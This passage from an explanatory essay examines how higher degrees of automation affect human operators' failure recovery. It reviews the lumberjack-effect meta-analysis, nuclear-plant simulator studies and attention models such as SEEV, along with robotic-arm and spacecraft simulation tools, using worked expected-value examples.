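| 3 | 83.3% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 94.3% | 1 in 18 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 1 in 168 |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 1 in 1,668 |

A designer who says automation starts to help at 70% reliability is assuming, probably without noticing, that failures with the aid are no worse than ordinary ones. That may be fair for an aid that helps someone sort mail, but for one that helps a controller separate airliners, the cost ratio could matter far more than the exact threshold on the first line of the table.

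The assumption that controllers resolve 55% of conflicts when the aid fails may also be too optimistic for the last line, because someone who sees one bad recommendation in 1,668 may be much less ready for it than someone who sees one in six. If controllers resolved only 30% of those conflicts, the aid could be wrong only about once in 3,334 conflicts before its failures outweighed its benefits. Engineers who had made the aid twice as reliable would then have gained almost nothing relative to the break-even point.

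## Whether failures cost more as automation increases

In the robotic-arm example, all of the autopilot's added failure cost came from an invented difference in miss rates, 20% with the guidance display and 60% with the autopilot. The lumberjack effect is the claim that real differences are in the same direction. An expected-value calculation also requires an estimate of how much the chance or cost of a bad outcome rises when the machine takes over more of the task.

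The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which pooled the results of 18 earlier studies. At least one later account says 16, probably because only 16 of them measured routine performance. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis against two critics in a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

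### How the researchers ranked automation and its effects

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward and asked colleagues for technical reports. They kept experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured at least one relevant outcome.

To rank the designs, they divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As with the cockpit aid, helping at a later stage or doing more of the work within a stage counted as more automation. Manual work ranked zero. These rules can't rank a machine that makes a patient's whole diagnosis against one that only suggests a few treatments, because the first does more within its stage but the second works at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

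The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results as well. A design that did significantly better than another got a higher rank, and designs that didn't differ significantly shared a rank. Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and routine performance is significantly better with the most automated one but doesn't differ significantly between the other two. The most automated design gets rank 3, and the other two each get 1.5.

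Kendall's tau measures how well two sets of ranks agree by comparing every pair of designs. It is +1 if the more automated design always has the higher-ranked result, −1 if it always has the lower-ranked one, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern. In the three-design example, two pairs agree and one is tied, which gives a tau of about 0.82. The researchers calculated a tau for each outcome in each experiment, then averaged them across experiments.

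| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on that task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Performance on other tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
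| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

### What they found

The best-supported result is that routine performance improves with more automation. Twelve of the 16 experiments found this, three found no relationship and one found the reverse. The improvement isn't surprising, since few people would build or study automation that made routine work worse.

The evidence on failures is weaker. In five of the nine experiments, people did worse after the automation failed if it had been doing more of the work. Three experiments found practically no relationship, and in one people did better. The p-value of about 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which checks both directions, would double it to about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

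Workload was more mixed. Operators reported less of it with more automation in six experiments, more in two and about the same in four.

Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. Wickens himself has called this effect weak and noted that it doesn't establish cause. One experiment had the largest trade-off the method can register, with a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for performance after a breakdown. Yet situation awareness in that experiment did not vary with the degree of automation, so the awareness measure didn't detect whatever hurt the operators' response to failure.

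The researchers also defined situation awareness broadly. Their measures included direct questions about what operators knew, but also errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem because the automation raised no alarm. Those errors are poor responses to automation failures, so a drop in an awareness score that includes them can't independently explain why people respond badly.

Driving research suggests one reason why automation reduces awareness by varying amounts. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers took up other tasks. Adaptive cruise control still requires the driver to attend to the road, while a highly automated car leaves her free to do something else. Vasta and Biondi likewise mention studies in which drivers looked away from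 the road much more once partial automation was on. The loss of awareness therefore depends partly on what else the operator can do, so two workplaces with the same machine could get different results.

The most striking results come from six experiments in which the more automated design crossed from analyzing information to choosing an action, which is close to the difference between a display and an autopilot. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely at this boundary, and they advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failures is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The −0.90 is a good reason to test designs on either side of the boundary, but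 it doesn't support much more than that.

### Why ranks don't give a slope

Suppose two experiments each compare a display with an autopilot. In the first, operators miss 20% of failures with the display and 22% with the autopilot. In the second, they miss 20% and 60%. Both experiments are large enough for the difference to be statistically significant. The ranks are the same in both experiments, so both get a tau of −1.

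The two results lead to opposite decisions for the robotic arm. At the failure rate and cost assumed earlier, the first autopilot adds $2 of expected loss to each operation and the second adds $40. The saving is $20, so only the first is worth installing.

An average tau of −0.34 therefore combines how often the experiments found a significant difference with how consistently those differences went in the same direction. It doesn't mean that performance after a failure is 34% worse, or show how much each step up in automation raises the miss rate. It also depends on sample size, because a trivial difference can be significant in a large experiment and count as a difference in rank, while a serious one can miss significance in a small experiment and count as a tie.

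Ranks also don't show the shape of the relationship, since a steady decline and a sudden drop can produce the same ranks. The researchers had considered whether failure response stays level up to a fairly high degree of automation and then drops. If so, a designer could automate up to that point with almost no loss in failure response. They found no sign of such a range and rejected the simple advice that medium automation is best. But they acknowledged that their data couldn't show whether the trade-off was linear.

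The meta-analysis also does not measure *m*, the probability that an operator fails to recover, which the comparison needs. Its failure score measures how well people did a task by hand after the automation had stopped completely. An operator who steers a little clumsily after an autopilot shuts off gets a worse score, but she may still recover in time from every failure.

The slope may also depend on the display. In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens counts 15 studies of automation transparency. Twelve found that it reduced the cost of automation failures, sometimes to zero, and none found an increase. The 2014 researchers looked for a similar pattern among their 18 experiments and didn't find one, though they thought they had too little data to rule it out. If transparency works as well as the slides suggest, a slope from experiments with poor displays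 would overstate the harm from a well-designed system.

Wickens also advises designers to resist very high degrees of automation in safety-critical systems. That advice may often be right, but it doesn't follow from the ranks alone. A highly automated system that fails once in ten million operations could be the safer choice even if its operators almost never recover from a failure.

### Whether the effect holds for experts

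Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, the participants were military personnel working outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning study the control of nuclear plants and other industrial processes, and their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment* lists simulator experiments going back to 1997. In their experience, models based on the degree of automation had been little use in predicting how professionals performed on complex tasks.

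They put the four non-student experiments in a table with one of their own and found no consistent pattern. Among the four, more automation went with better routine performance for airline pilots, worse performance in one of the military experiments, and no difference in the other two. This is a fair reason not to apply the average from student experiments to a control room. The table provides much less evidence about failures, because only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown. Its tau was zero. The controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference (p = 0.14) was counted as a tie.

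Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a direct test of the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of professional operators worked in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Each crew followed written procedures by hand and with three different degrees of computer support. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The automated procedure couldn't continue because the conditions for its next step weren't met. The crews had to recognize the problem and close a separate block valve, both during the test and after later disturbances.

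The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews responded. Jamieson and Skraaning measured the crews' situation awareness by asking which plant readings were important, and found that it improved with more automation. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed rather than the computerized procedures. A more capable assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so a flat result is little evidence of what happens when the assistant itself fails. They also objected that knowing which readings are important is different from knowing their current values, and that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with the failure response. The operators'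 ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since they reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

The number of crews matters at least as much for the slope. Suppose two of eight crews mishandled a fault at a low degree of automation and four of eight did so at a high one. The miss rate would rise by 25 percentage points, but with so few crews the difference would be far from significant. In the robotic-arm example, a rise of that size adds $25 of expected loss per operation, more than the $20 the autopilot saves. A result that isn't significant can therefore be compatible with a slope steep enough to reverse the decision.

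Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios. They put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 94% and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). That makes a steep slope less likely for this kind of procedure support. But power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, and the size that matters to a designer depends on her costs. For the arm, it is a rise of about 20 percentage points in the miss rate, the point at which the added loss cancels the saving. For a plant where a missed failure costs 50 times as much and everything else is the same, it would be 0.4 points, which is too small for any experiment with a few dozen crews to detect.

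Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well the effect carries over to real workplaces. Accident reports often suggest that it does, but they can't be used to estimate how much worse recovery gets as automation increases, because they leave out the failures that operators caught and the flights on which nothing went wrong. A control room designer probably does best to treat that amount as unknown. She can calculate how large it would have to be to change her choice, then ask whether her operators could plausibly be that much worse at recovering.

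### What counts as a failure

Whether the stuck valve counts as an automation failure also depends on the definition. The computerized procedure was working as its designers intended, but from the crew's side it had stopped and left them with a problem. The experiment is evidence about the slope only if that counts as a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have classified it both ways, since their 2018 table lists what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance.

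In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew 15 commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what a model of human performance can explain. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke restates the narrow extreme as counting only failures of the support system itself, and the broad extreme as including any human misconception. Wickens usually defines failure broadly, but his objection to the nuclear experiment depends on the narrow definition.

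Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation events to argue against the narrow definition. They sort failures by how they arise into three types: elementary failures, such as a loss of power; systemic failures, as when automation responds correctly to a faulty sensor; and breakdowns in interaction, such as a switch to a mode that the operator can't see. They put human and organizational slips, such as accidentally turning the automation off, in a separate group.

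Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, also go beyond broken devices to include working automation that doesn't deliver its intended function. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues instead that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it performs as designed but still leads to a safety event.

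In an expected-value calculation, the definition of failure affects both *p* and the average cost of a failure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robotic arm performs a million operations on autopilot. In 100 of them, the autopilot malfunctions, and each malfunction costs an average of $400,000 more than it would with the display. In another 900, the autopilot follows its programming but surprises the operator, perhaps by resuming an old path after a pause. These surprises can't happen with the display, and each costs an average of $10,000 in delay and minor damage.

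| Definition of failure | Failures per million operations | *p* | Average added cost | Expected added cost per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions only | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $400,000 | $40 |
| Malfunctions and surprises | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $49,000 | $49 |

Under the broad definition, failures are ten times as frequent and cost about an eighth as much on average. Either definition gives the right answer if the designer accounts for every cost. The narrow one counts the surprises as part of ordinary operation, so she must subtract their $9 per operation from the routine gain. With a $20 saving on each trouble-free operation, the autopilot loses about $29 per operation under either definition.

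A designer who uses the narrow definition may leave out the cost of surprises, because she may measure the routine gain only on runs that went smoothly. If the autopilot saved $45 on such runs, she would compare that with the $40 expected cost of malfunctions and install it, although the expected cost including surprises is $49. Mixing the definitions causes larger errors. Someone who takes *p* from an engineer's log of malfunctions and the average cost from incident reports that include surprises would multiply 1 in 10,000 by $49,000 and get an expected loss of $4.90. The opposite mix, 1 in 1,000 times $400,000, gives $400.

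Under the broad definition, *p* also depends on the operators. If training halved the number of surprises, the failure rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The average cost of a failure would rise from $49,000 to about $81,000, because malfunctions would make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The training would still save $4.50 per operation, but a manager who watched only the average cost of a failure might think it had made things worse.

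The slope also has to match the definition of failure. The failure scores in the 2014 meta-analysis come from complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. An operator knows when her autopilot has stopped working, but she may not notice when it is following the wrong path. Her chance of recovering from a wrong path could be much lower than from a breakdown, or higher if the deviation is slow and easy to see. A designer who counts all 1,000 events as failures but takes her miss rate from breakdown experiments would be applying it to 900 events of a kind those experiments never tested.

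## Predicting missed failures on a robotic arm

Miss rates are especially hard to get for a machine that hasn't been built, because nobody can count the failures its operators miss. Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011), in *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, describe an alternative for NASA's space robotics, in which a simulated operator controls a simulated arm. A mission planner can change the automation and run the simulation again without recruiting participants. Whether the simulated operator catches a failure depends largely on where she is looking when it happens.

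### Where an operator looks

The simulation uses a model called SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. The model divides the workplace into areas, such as a camera view or a panel of readings, and gives each area a score:

salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Salience is how much the area stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes there, which grows with distance. Expectancy is the operator's estimate of how likely she is to see something new there, which modelers usually base on how often the display changes. Value is the importance of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task. Modelers can weight the four terms differently. The simulated eyes go more often to areas with higher scores.

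Wickens points out that people rarely check a display that seldom changes and sits at the edge of the workspace, even if they consider it important.

An extended version, NSEEV, adds noticing. The simulated eyes scan the workplace until an event appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value. A flashing red warning is salient and worth noticing, though the operator may not expect it. A vehicle that strays onto a runway is also worth noticing, but it may be neither salient nor expected. The farther the event is from where the eyes are pointing, the longer it takes to notice. The eyes are in a different place on each run, so many runs produce a range of noticing times. The model counts the event as missed if the eyes don't reach it before a cutoff. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, set the cutoff at 7.5 seconds and assumed two looks per second,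 which gave the simulated pilot about 15 looks to find the event.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a change in expectancy changes the miss rate. Suppose one display shows whether the robotic arm is heading for the table. With the guidance line, its salience is 0.2, its effort 0.4, its expectancy 0.8 and its value 0.4, for a score of 1.0. The other displays' scores add up to 9. If looks are proportional to scores and independent of each other, the display gets one look in ten, and the chance that all 15 looks go elsewhere is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21%.

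With the autopilot, the arm moves smoothly and has never gone wrong, so expectancy drops to 0.1 and the score to 0.3. The operator now directs about 3% of her looks at the display and misses the failure 61% of the time. These rates are almost the same as the 20% and 60% in the original robotic-arm example. The calculation doesn't include how conscientious the operator is; she looks at the display less because there has been less to see on it.

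A designer can use the same arithmetic to test a remedy. Moving the display next to the main camera view might cut its effort from 0.4 to zero. The display's score with the autopilot would rise to 0.7, and the miss rate would fall to about 33%. At the failure rate and cost assumed earlier, the autopilot would add about $12 of expected loss per operation compared with the original guidance display, less than the $20 it saves.

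### The test against pilots' missed events

In 2009, Wickens and colleagues tested NSEEV on 25 studies in which pilots in realistic flight simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft in their path or a warning light. In automation research, a *black swan failure* is a rare failure that the operator does not expect. The researchers used "black swan" more broadly, for any truly surprising event, which in practice meant the first or only one in an experiment. They called later events "gray swans" because pilots who had already seen one surprise might be ready for another. On average, pilots missed 32% of the events.

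The researchers chose three comparisons for the model to predict. One was between the first event outside the window and later ones there, and another was between later events outside and later ones in the cockpit. The third was between flying with and without a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the flight path on a screen for the pilot to follow. The researchers set the model's parameters to match each of the six conditions and ran it 1,000 times per condition. For example, a black swan had an expectancy of 0 and a gray swan 0.2.

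The article gives the ratio of the observed difference to the predicted one for each comparison, from which the predicted differences below follow.

| Comparison | Observed miss rates | Observed difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event outside the window vs. later ones | 50% vs. 23% | 27 points | About 10 points |
| Later events in the cockpit vs. outside | 41% vs. 23% | 18 points | About 11 points |
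| First event outside, with vs. without the highway display | 55% vs. 33% | 22 points | About 23 points |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. This is a respectable result for a model that started out as a description of eye movements. If the six points were independent, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. They aren't fully independent, though, because the 23% for later events outside the window appears in two of the comparisons.

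The test wasn't entirely independent of the model either. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second cutoff. It gave the best fit to an earlier experiment on cockpit mode indicators and the best correlation with the miss rates the model was supposed to predict.

The cutoff may suit a small indicator that changes once and then looks normal. It seems less suitable for an arm moving toward a table, because the problem becomes easier to see as the arm gets closer. In the simplified example, allowing 15 seconds instead of 7.5 would reduce the autopilot's miss rate from 61% to 37%. The researchers had hoped to include accident reports in their data, but in nearly all the relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the event, and a pilot can notice an event too late without being counted as having missed it.

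The most worrying result for the robotic arm is in the first row of the table, where the observed effect of surprise was 2.7 times as large as the predicted one. Part of the gap may be due to the highway display, which was more common in the studies of first events. The researchers also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, so that lowering expectancy from 0.2 to 0 doesn't capture the change. The autopilot's extra misses come largely from low expectancy, so a model that understates the effect of low expectancy will tend to make autopilots look safer than they are.

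The evidence on expectancy isn't consistent, though. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit whether or not the event was the first, which surprised the researchers. They didn't include that comparison in the test. An arm operator works mostly from screens, so it isn't clear which of the two results applies to her.

The highway display closely resembles the arm's guidance line, and pilots using it missed many more surprising events outside the window. A line that helps people steer can also hold their attention. Whether this makes them miss a problem probably depends on where the problem appears. An operator following a bad line into a table is at least looking at the right part of the scene, while a pilot watching a screen may never see the aircraft ahead.

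After the test, Wickens and colleagues applied the model to proposed cockpit procedures. The model predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window, or 83% if he was also dealing with an engine failure. Both figures are for a single pilot, and a second one might catch some of what the first missed.

The same model of noticing is part of the Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT), which evaluates designs for an airliner's flight management system, the computer that helps pilots plan and fly a route. The designer enters the layout of the displays and controls, and ADAT rates six aspects of the design, including how noticeable its mode changes are and how complex its modes are. Five raters, four of them with flying experience, used it to evaluate three systems. As the raters expected, a commercial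 system with known problems came last, a newer one intended to fix earlier problems came second, and one that human factors specialists had developed to reduce complexity came first. But a random ranking of three systems would match the expected order one time in six. The test also didn't measure how many mode changes pilots would miss with each design, which an expected-value calculation would need.

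### A simulated operator for a simulated arm

MIDAS-FAST, the tool that grew out of the 2011 project, predicts what happens during a whole robotic-arm mission. In the version that Sebok and colleagues describe, the user first chooses where the arm has to go, places tables and no-fly zones in its way, and specifies what the automation does, how reliable it is and how it fails. The user also sets the operator's level of expertise to novice, experienced or expert.

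The simulated arm comes from BORIS, a program that NASA uses to train people in robotic control. The arm has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and works in a virtual room 30 meters long. The room has seven camera positions, but the operator can display only three views at once.

The simulated operator, called MORRIS, decides how to move the arm, when to stop it, which control mode to use and which cameras to display. Some of these decisions follow fixed rules, such as switching to slow control when the end of the arm is within 1.6 meters of the target. Others depend on how hard it is to relate a camera view to the arm's movements. If a camera faces the operator, for example, an arm moving to the operator's left may appear to go right on the screen. The model penalizes awkward views like this by lowering their value in SEEV. The operator then looks at them less and may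 choose a different camera.

The two programs run in a loop. MORRIS sends commands to the arm, and BORIS moves it and sends the new camera views and readings back to MORRIS. At each moment, SEEV determines which view the operator is looking at. If she is concentrating on the end of the arm as it approaches the target, she may not check the display that shows its elbow about to hit something. In *MIDAS-FAST*, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues list the tool's outputs, including the arm's path, the operator's visual scanning, workload and situation awareness, and her response to an automation failure.

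The degree of automation affects the operator's attention through the expectancy term in SEEV. An operator steering by hand makes constant small corrections, so the display that shows the arm's path keeps changing and she keeps looking at it. The guidance line makes steering easier, but she still has to compare the arm with the line. With the autopilot, the arm moves more smoothly and she has less reason to expect an error, both of which lower expectancy. She therefore looks less often at the display where an error would show, notices the error later, and is more likely to let the arm reach the table or a no-fly zone before she stops it.

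The simulation uses this chain of effects to explain the lumberjack effect, which the pooled rankings of earlier experiments couldn't explain. The chain also makes the explanation easier to test, since researchers could use an eye tracker to check whether operators who miss a failure had stopped looking at the relevant display.

### The experiment

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants control a simulated arm. According to Wickens's slides, the participants first practiced for several hours with automation that was always right. They then completed seven trials. The coordinates were correct on the first six, but on the seventh they were wrong and led the arm into a table. The warning that should have sounded as the arm approached the table also failed.

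Operators steering by hand had no line, so the researchers misled them by giving them the wrong coordinates directly. The main measure of failure response was how often the arm hit the table or entered the no-fly zone around it.

| | Manual control | Guidance line | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy with correct coordinates | Baseline | Better | Best |
| Workload with correct coordinates | Baseline | Lower | Lowest |
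| Collisions and near misses with wrong coordinates | Baseline | Little or no higher | Much higher |

The guidance line gave operators some of the routine benefit and did almost no harm when it was wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable, because it helps with ordinary work and avoids potential catastrophes. That is a reasonable choice if failures are common enough or serious enough, but the experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers set the failure rate.

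The experiment measures what people do when the coordinates are wrong and the warning also fails, so a designer who applies its miss rate to every case of wrong coordinates may greatly overstate the danger. Suppose that the warning fails in one case in 100, independently of the coordinates, and that operators always obey it when it sounds. If the coordinates are wrong once in 10,000 operations, the operator has to catch the error unaided only once in a million operations. The autopilot's added expected loss then falls from $40 per operation to 40 cents. But if the warning calculates its distances from the same wrong coordinates, the two will fail together and the added expected loss will remain $40 per operation.

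If the 36 participants were divided evenly, each condition had only 12 first failures, and an observed miss rate of 60% would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points. The participants weren't astronauts, who receive hundreds of hours of robotic training. This training might make astronauts better at spotting a bad path, but it might also give them much more experience with automation that works.

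### Correlation and calibration

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2015), in *Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency*, compared the simulation with the experiment. The correlation between predicted and observed results was 0.97, but it was calculated from only three points, one for each condition.

A straight line can pass through any two points, so their correlation is always +1 or −1 unless one of the variables doesn't change. With three points, if the predictions were unrelated to the results and both were normally distributed, a correlation at least as strong as 0.97 in either direction would still occur about 16% of the time (the two-sided p-value). That is close to the one-in-six chance that ADAT would rank three designs correctly by luck. The researchers predicted the direction, which would justify halving the figure to 8%, but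 even that isn't strong evidence.

The correlation is even less informative because the guidance line caused little additional harm, so its observed miss rate was close to that of manual control, while the autopilot's was far from both. A model that gets the autopilot roughly right can therefore score very well even if it is wrong about the other two. Suppose the true miss rates are 15% by hand, 20% with the line and 60% with the autopilot, and a model predicts 25%, 20% and 55%. It puts manual control and the guidance line in the wrong order, yet its correlation with the true rates is also 0.97.

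*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed magnitudes. A high correlation does not guarantee it, because doubling every prediction or lowering it by 10 points leaves the correlation unchanged. Either change would alter an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the miss rate by the cost of a miss.

Wickens acknowledges a calibration error in the arm simulation. He notes on his plot that people did worse than the model predicted, and explains that "the eyeball is attending" but "the mindball is not." SEEV predicts when the eyes reach a display, but a person can look at a display without realizing that something is wrong. This seems especially likely with wrong coordinates, because the arm was following its line exactly and the operator had to realize that the line itself led into the table.

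An invented example shows how much such an error can matter. The model predicts exactly 40% of the true miss rate for each of the three designs, so it ranks them correctly and the correlation is 1. As before, failures occur once in 10,000 operations and a missed failure costs $1 million.

| | Manual control | Guidance line | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted miss rate | 6% | 8% | 24% |
| True miss rate | 15% | 20% | 60% |
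| Predicted failure loss per operation | $6 | $8 | $24 |
| True failure loss per operation | $15 | $20 | $60 |

According to the model, the autopilot adds $16 of expected loss per operation compared with the guidance line. It saves about $20, so the designer installs it and expects to gain about $4 per operation. But the true added loss is $40, so she loses about $20 per operation. The true difference is 2.5 times the predicted one, which is a plausible error for the model because the effect of surprise observed in the pilot studies was 2.7 times the predicted effect.

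Some calibration errors don't change the decision. If the model had predicted 5%, 10% and 50%, each figure would be 10 points too low, but the difference between the line and the autopilot would still be 40 points, so the designer would correctly reject the autopilot. But she would underestimate the cost of failures by $10 per operation under every design, which would matter if she were setting aside money for repairs or had to meet a safety limit.

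The invented figures can also be used to separate looking from understanding. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 92% of operators with the guidance line and 76% of those with the autopilot look at the error in time. To produce the true miss rates, about 87% of the operators who look would have to recognize the problem when using the guidance line, but only about 53% when using the autopilot. Wickens gives a reason to expect such a gap. People remember and understand a situation better when they have been acting in it themselves, and an operator with an autopilot does little but watch. Moving the display closer would then help less than SEEV predicts, because almost half of the additional looks would still not lead the operator to stop the arm.

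A designer could improve the model's calibration by testing some operators on one real design and using the result to adjust its predictions for other designs. If the model predicts that people will miss 24% of failures with the current autopilot and they miss 60%, she could multiply its predictions by 2.5. A redesigned autopilot with a predicted miss rate of 12% would then have an adjusted rate of 30%. Compared with the guidance line's 20%, it would add $10 of expected loss per operation, so it would be worth installing. This assumes that the model's error is proportionally the same for both autopilots. If she tests only 12 people, the estimate is also imprecise. The true rate for the current autopilot could be anywhere from about 32% to 88%, which puts the redesigned one between 16% and 44%, and at the upper end it would still cost more than it saves.

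She also has to check what the validated number measures. Wickens's slides compare the predictions with the rate of collisions and near misses, while the poster by Sebok and colleagues reports the same correlation of 0.97 for the probability of detecting automation failures. The two measures can differ because an operator may notice a bad path and still fail to stop the arm in time. The collision rate is closer to *m*, the chance of failing to recover, because only it includes what happens after the operator notices.

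## Predicting recovery time after an unexpected failure on a spacecraft

An operator who notices a failure has to work out what is wrong and fix it, often with another job waiting. S-PRINT, the Space Performance Research Integration Tool, predicts how long that takes. Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* describes the case that NASA wanted the tool to cover. On a mission of six months or more, a tired astronaut with too little to do suddenly has too much to do when an automation failure needs immediate diagnosis. Ground staff now monitor much of the equipment on the International Space Station, but on a distant mission their messages would arrive too late to help.

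### One run of the tool

In the main scenario of Sebok, Wickens and Sargent's *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, an astronaut uses a robotic arm to carry a colleague while also monitoring the system that controls the cabin's atmosphere. To set up a run, the user loads the scenario, selects an automation mode and specifies how reliable that mode is for each kind of failure. The user then chooses whether a failure will occur, which one, and how salient its sign is. For example, the aid that diagnoses cabin faults might give no advice when an oxygen valve sticks, although its warning box still lights up.

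The tool converts these settings into penalties, and their sum lengthens the simulated astronaut's task times. The simulation is discrete-event, meaning it jumps from one event to the next (the valve sticks, the astronaut stops the arm, she finishes her diagnosis) instead of following every instant. Each task has a range of possible durations, so repeated runs produce a range of recovery times.

The failure also changes which tasks she has to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that she takes 5 seconds to notice a fault, 10 to read the aid's advice and 35 to carry out the repair, or 50 seconds in all. Without advice, she needs 50 seconds to diagnose the fault herself, which brings the total to 90. The penalties then apply to that longer list of tasks:

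recovery time = 90 seconds × (1 + degree penalty + reliability penalty + missing-alert penalty).

If each penalty can be at most 0.3, the predicted recovery time after losing a highly automated, highly reliable aid is 144 seconds with an alert and 171 seconds without one. The formula simplifies the tool's method, and the numbers do not come from the tool.

Two other models, one of fatigue and one of task switching, also affect the result. *Using Empirical Research and Computational Modeling to Predict Operator Response* (Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) describes the meta-analyses behind them, one on poor sleep and one on how people choose between tasks. In the fatigue model, an astronaut who has just woken up performs 35% worse than a rested one, and recovers half of that loss in 15 minutes and all of it in 30. The task-switching model predicts whether she stays with the arm or turns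 to the cabin, based on how interesting, important, difficult and salient each task is.

People may be able to compensate for fatigue when they handle a failure. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had 49 people manage a simulated cabin atmosphere at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The early group was no less accurate at diagnosing faults and no slower to bring the cabin back into range. They also checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, apparently to make up for being tired. But they hadn't been kept awake all night, so the result is weak evidence of how an astronaut who has slept badly for weeks would perform.

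### What goes into the penalty

The 2015 version has three equally weighted penalties, for the degree of automation, its reliability and the absence of an alert. The missing-alert penalty applies when a sensor fails but the screen keeps showing plausible readings. It doesn't apply if the screen goes blank or displays a large X, because the astronaut can easily see that something is wrong.

When the developers described the function again in 2017, they listed four components: degree, reliability, the salience of the failure indication, and the type of failure, which separates an aid that gives wrong advice from one that gives none. The change from three factors to four may mostly reflect how they were counted. Sebok's slides from April 2015, *Predicting Human Performance in Unexpected Events*, still listed three factors but put "failure type and salience" in parentheses after the missing-alert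 penalty.

If the weights remain equal, splitting one component into two would change the predictions, even without new evidence about astronauts. When the alert and the type of failure form one of three components, they can contribute at most a third of the maximum penalty. When salience and failure type are two of four components, together they can contribute half.

Equal weights are a sensible starting point when there is too little data to estimate better ones, but they can lead a designer to choose the wrong change. Suppose the aid in the 171-second example has no alert, and the designer can make only one change: add an alert, or reduce the degree of automation enough to cut its penalty from 0.3 to 0.1. According to the formula, the alert saves 27 seconds and the reduction in automation saves 18. If the degree of automation matters twice as much as the formula assumes, the reduction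 saves 36 seconds and is the better choice.

The size of each penalty is also uncertain. The degree penalty is based on the 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled ranks and is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The developers describe degree, reliability and salience as ordinal scales, but adding them treats every step on a scale as equally large.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to rescue

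The reliability penalty grows as the automation becomes more reliable. Like the arm operator with an autopilot, an astronaut who doesn't expect a failure looks for one less often and has had less practice repairing the system. Sebok and colleagues support the penalty with the review of events that pilots missed in flight simulators. However, that review mainly compared first surprises with later ones, and an unreliable machine can also cause a first surprise.

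More reliable automation can reduce the total time spent on recovery even if each recovery takes longer. Suppose an engineer cuts failures from 1 in 100 operations to 1 in 1,000, and the average recovery time rises from 100 seconds to 150. The expected recovery time per operation falls from 1 second to 0.15 seconds. The change could still increase total harm if the extra 50 seconds took the astronaut past a point where the damage became much worse, but the average harm per failure would have to rise more than tenfold.

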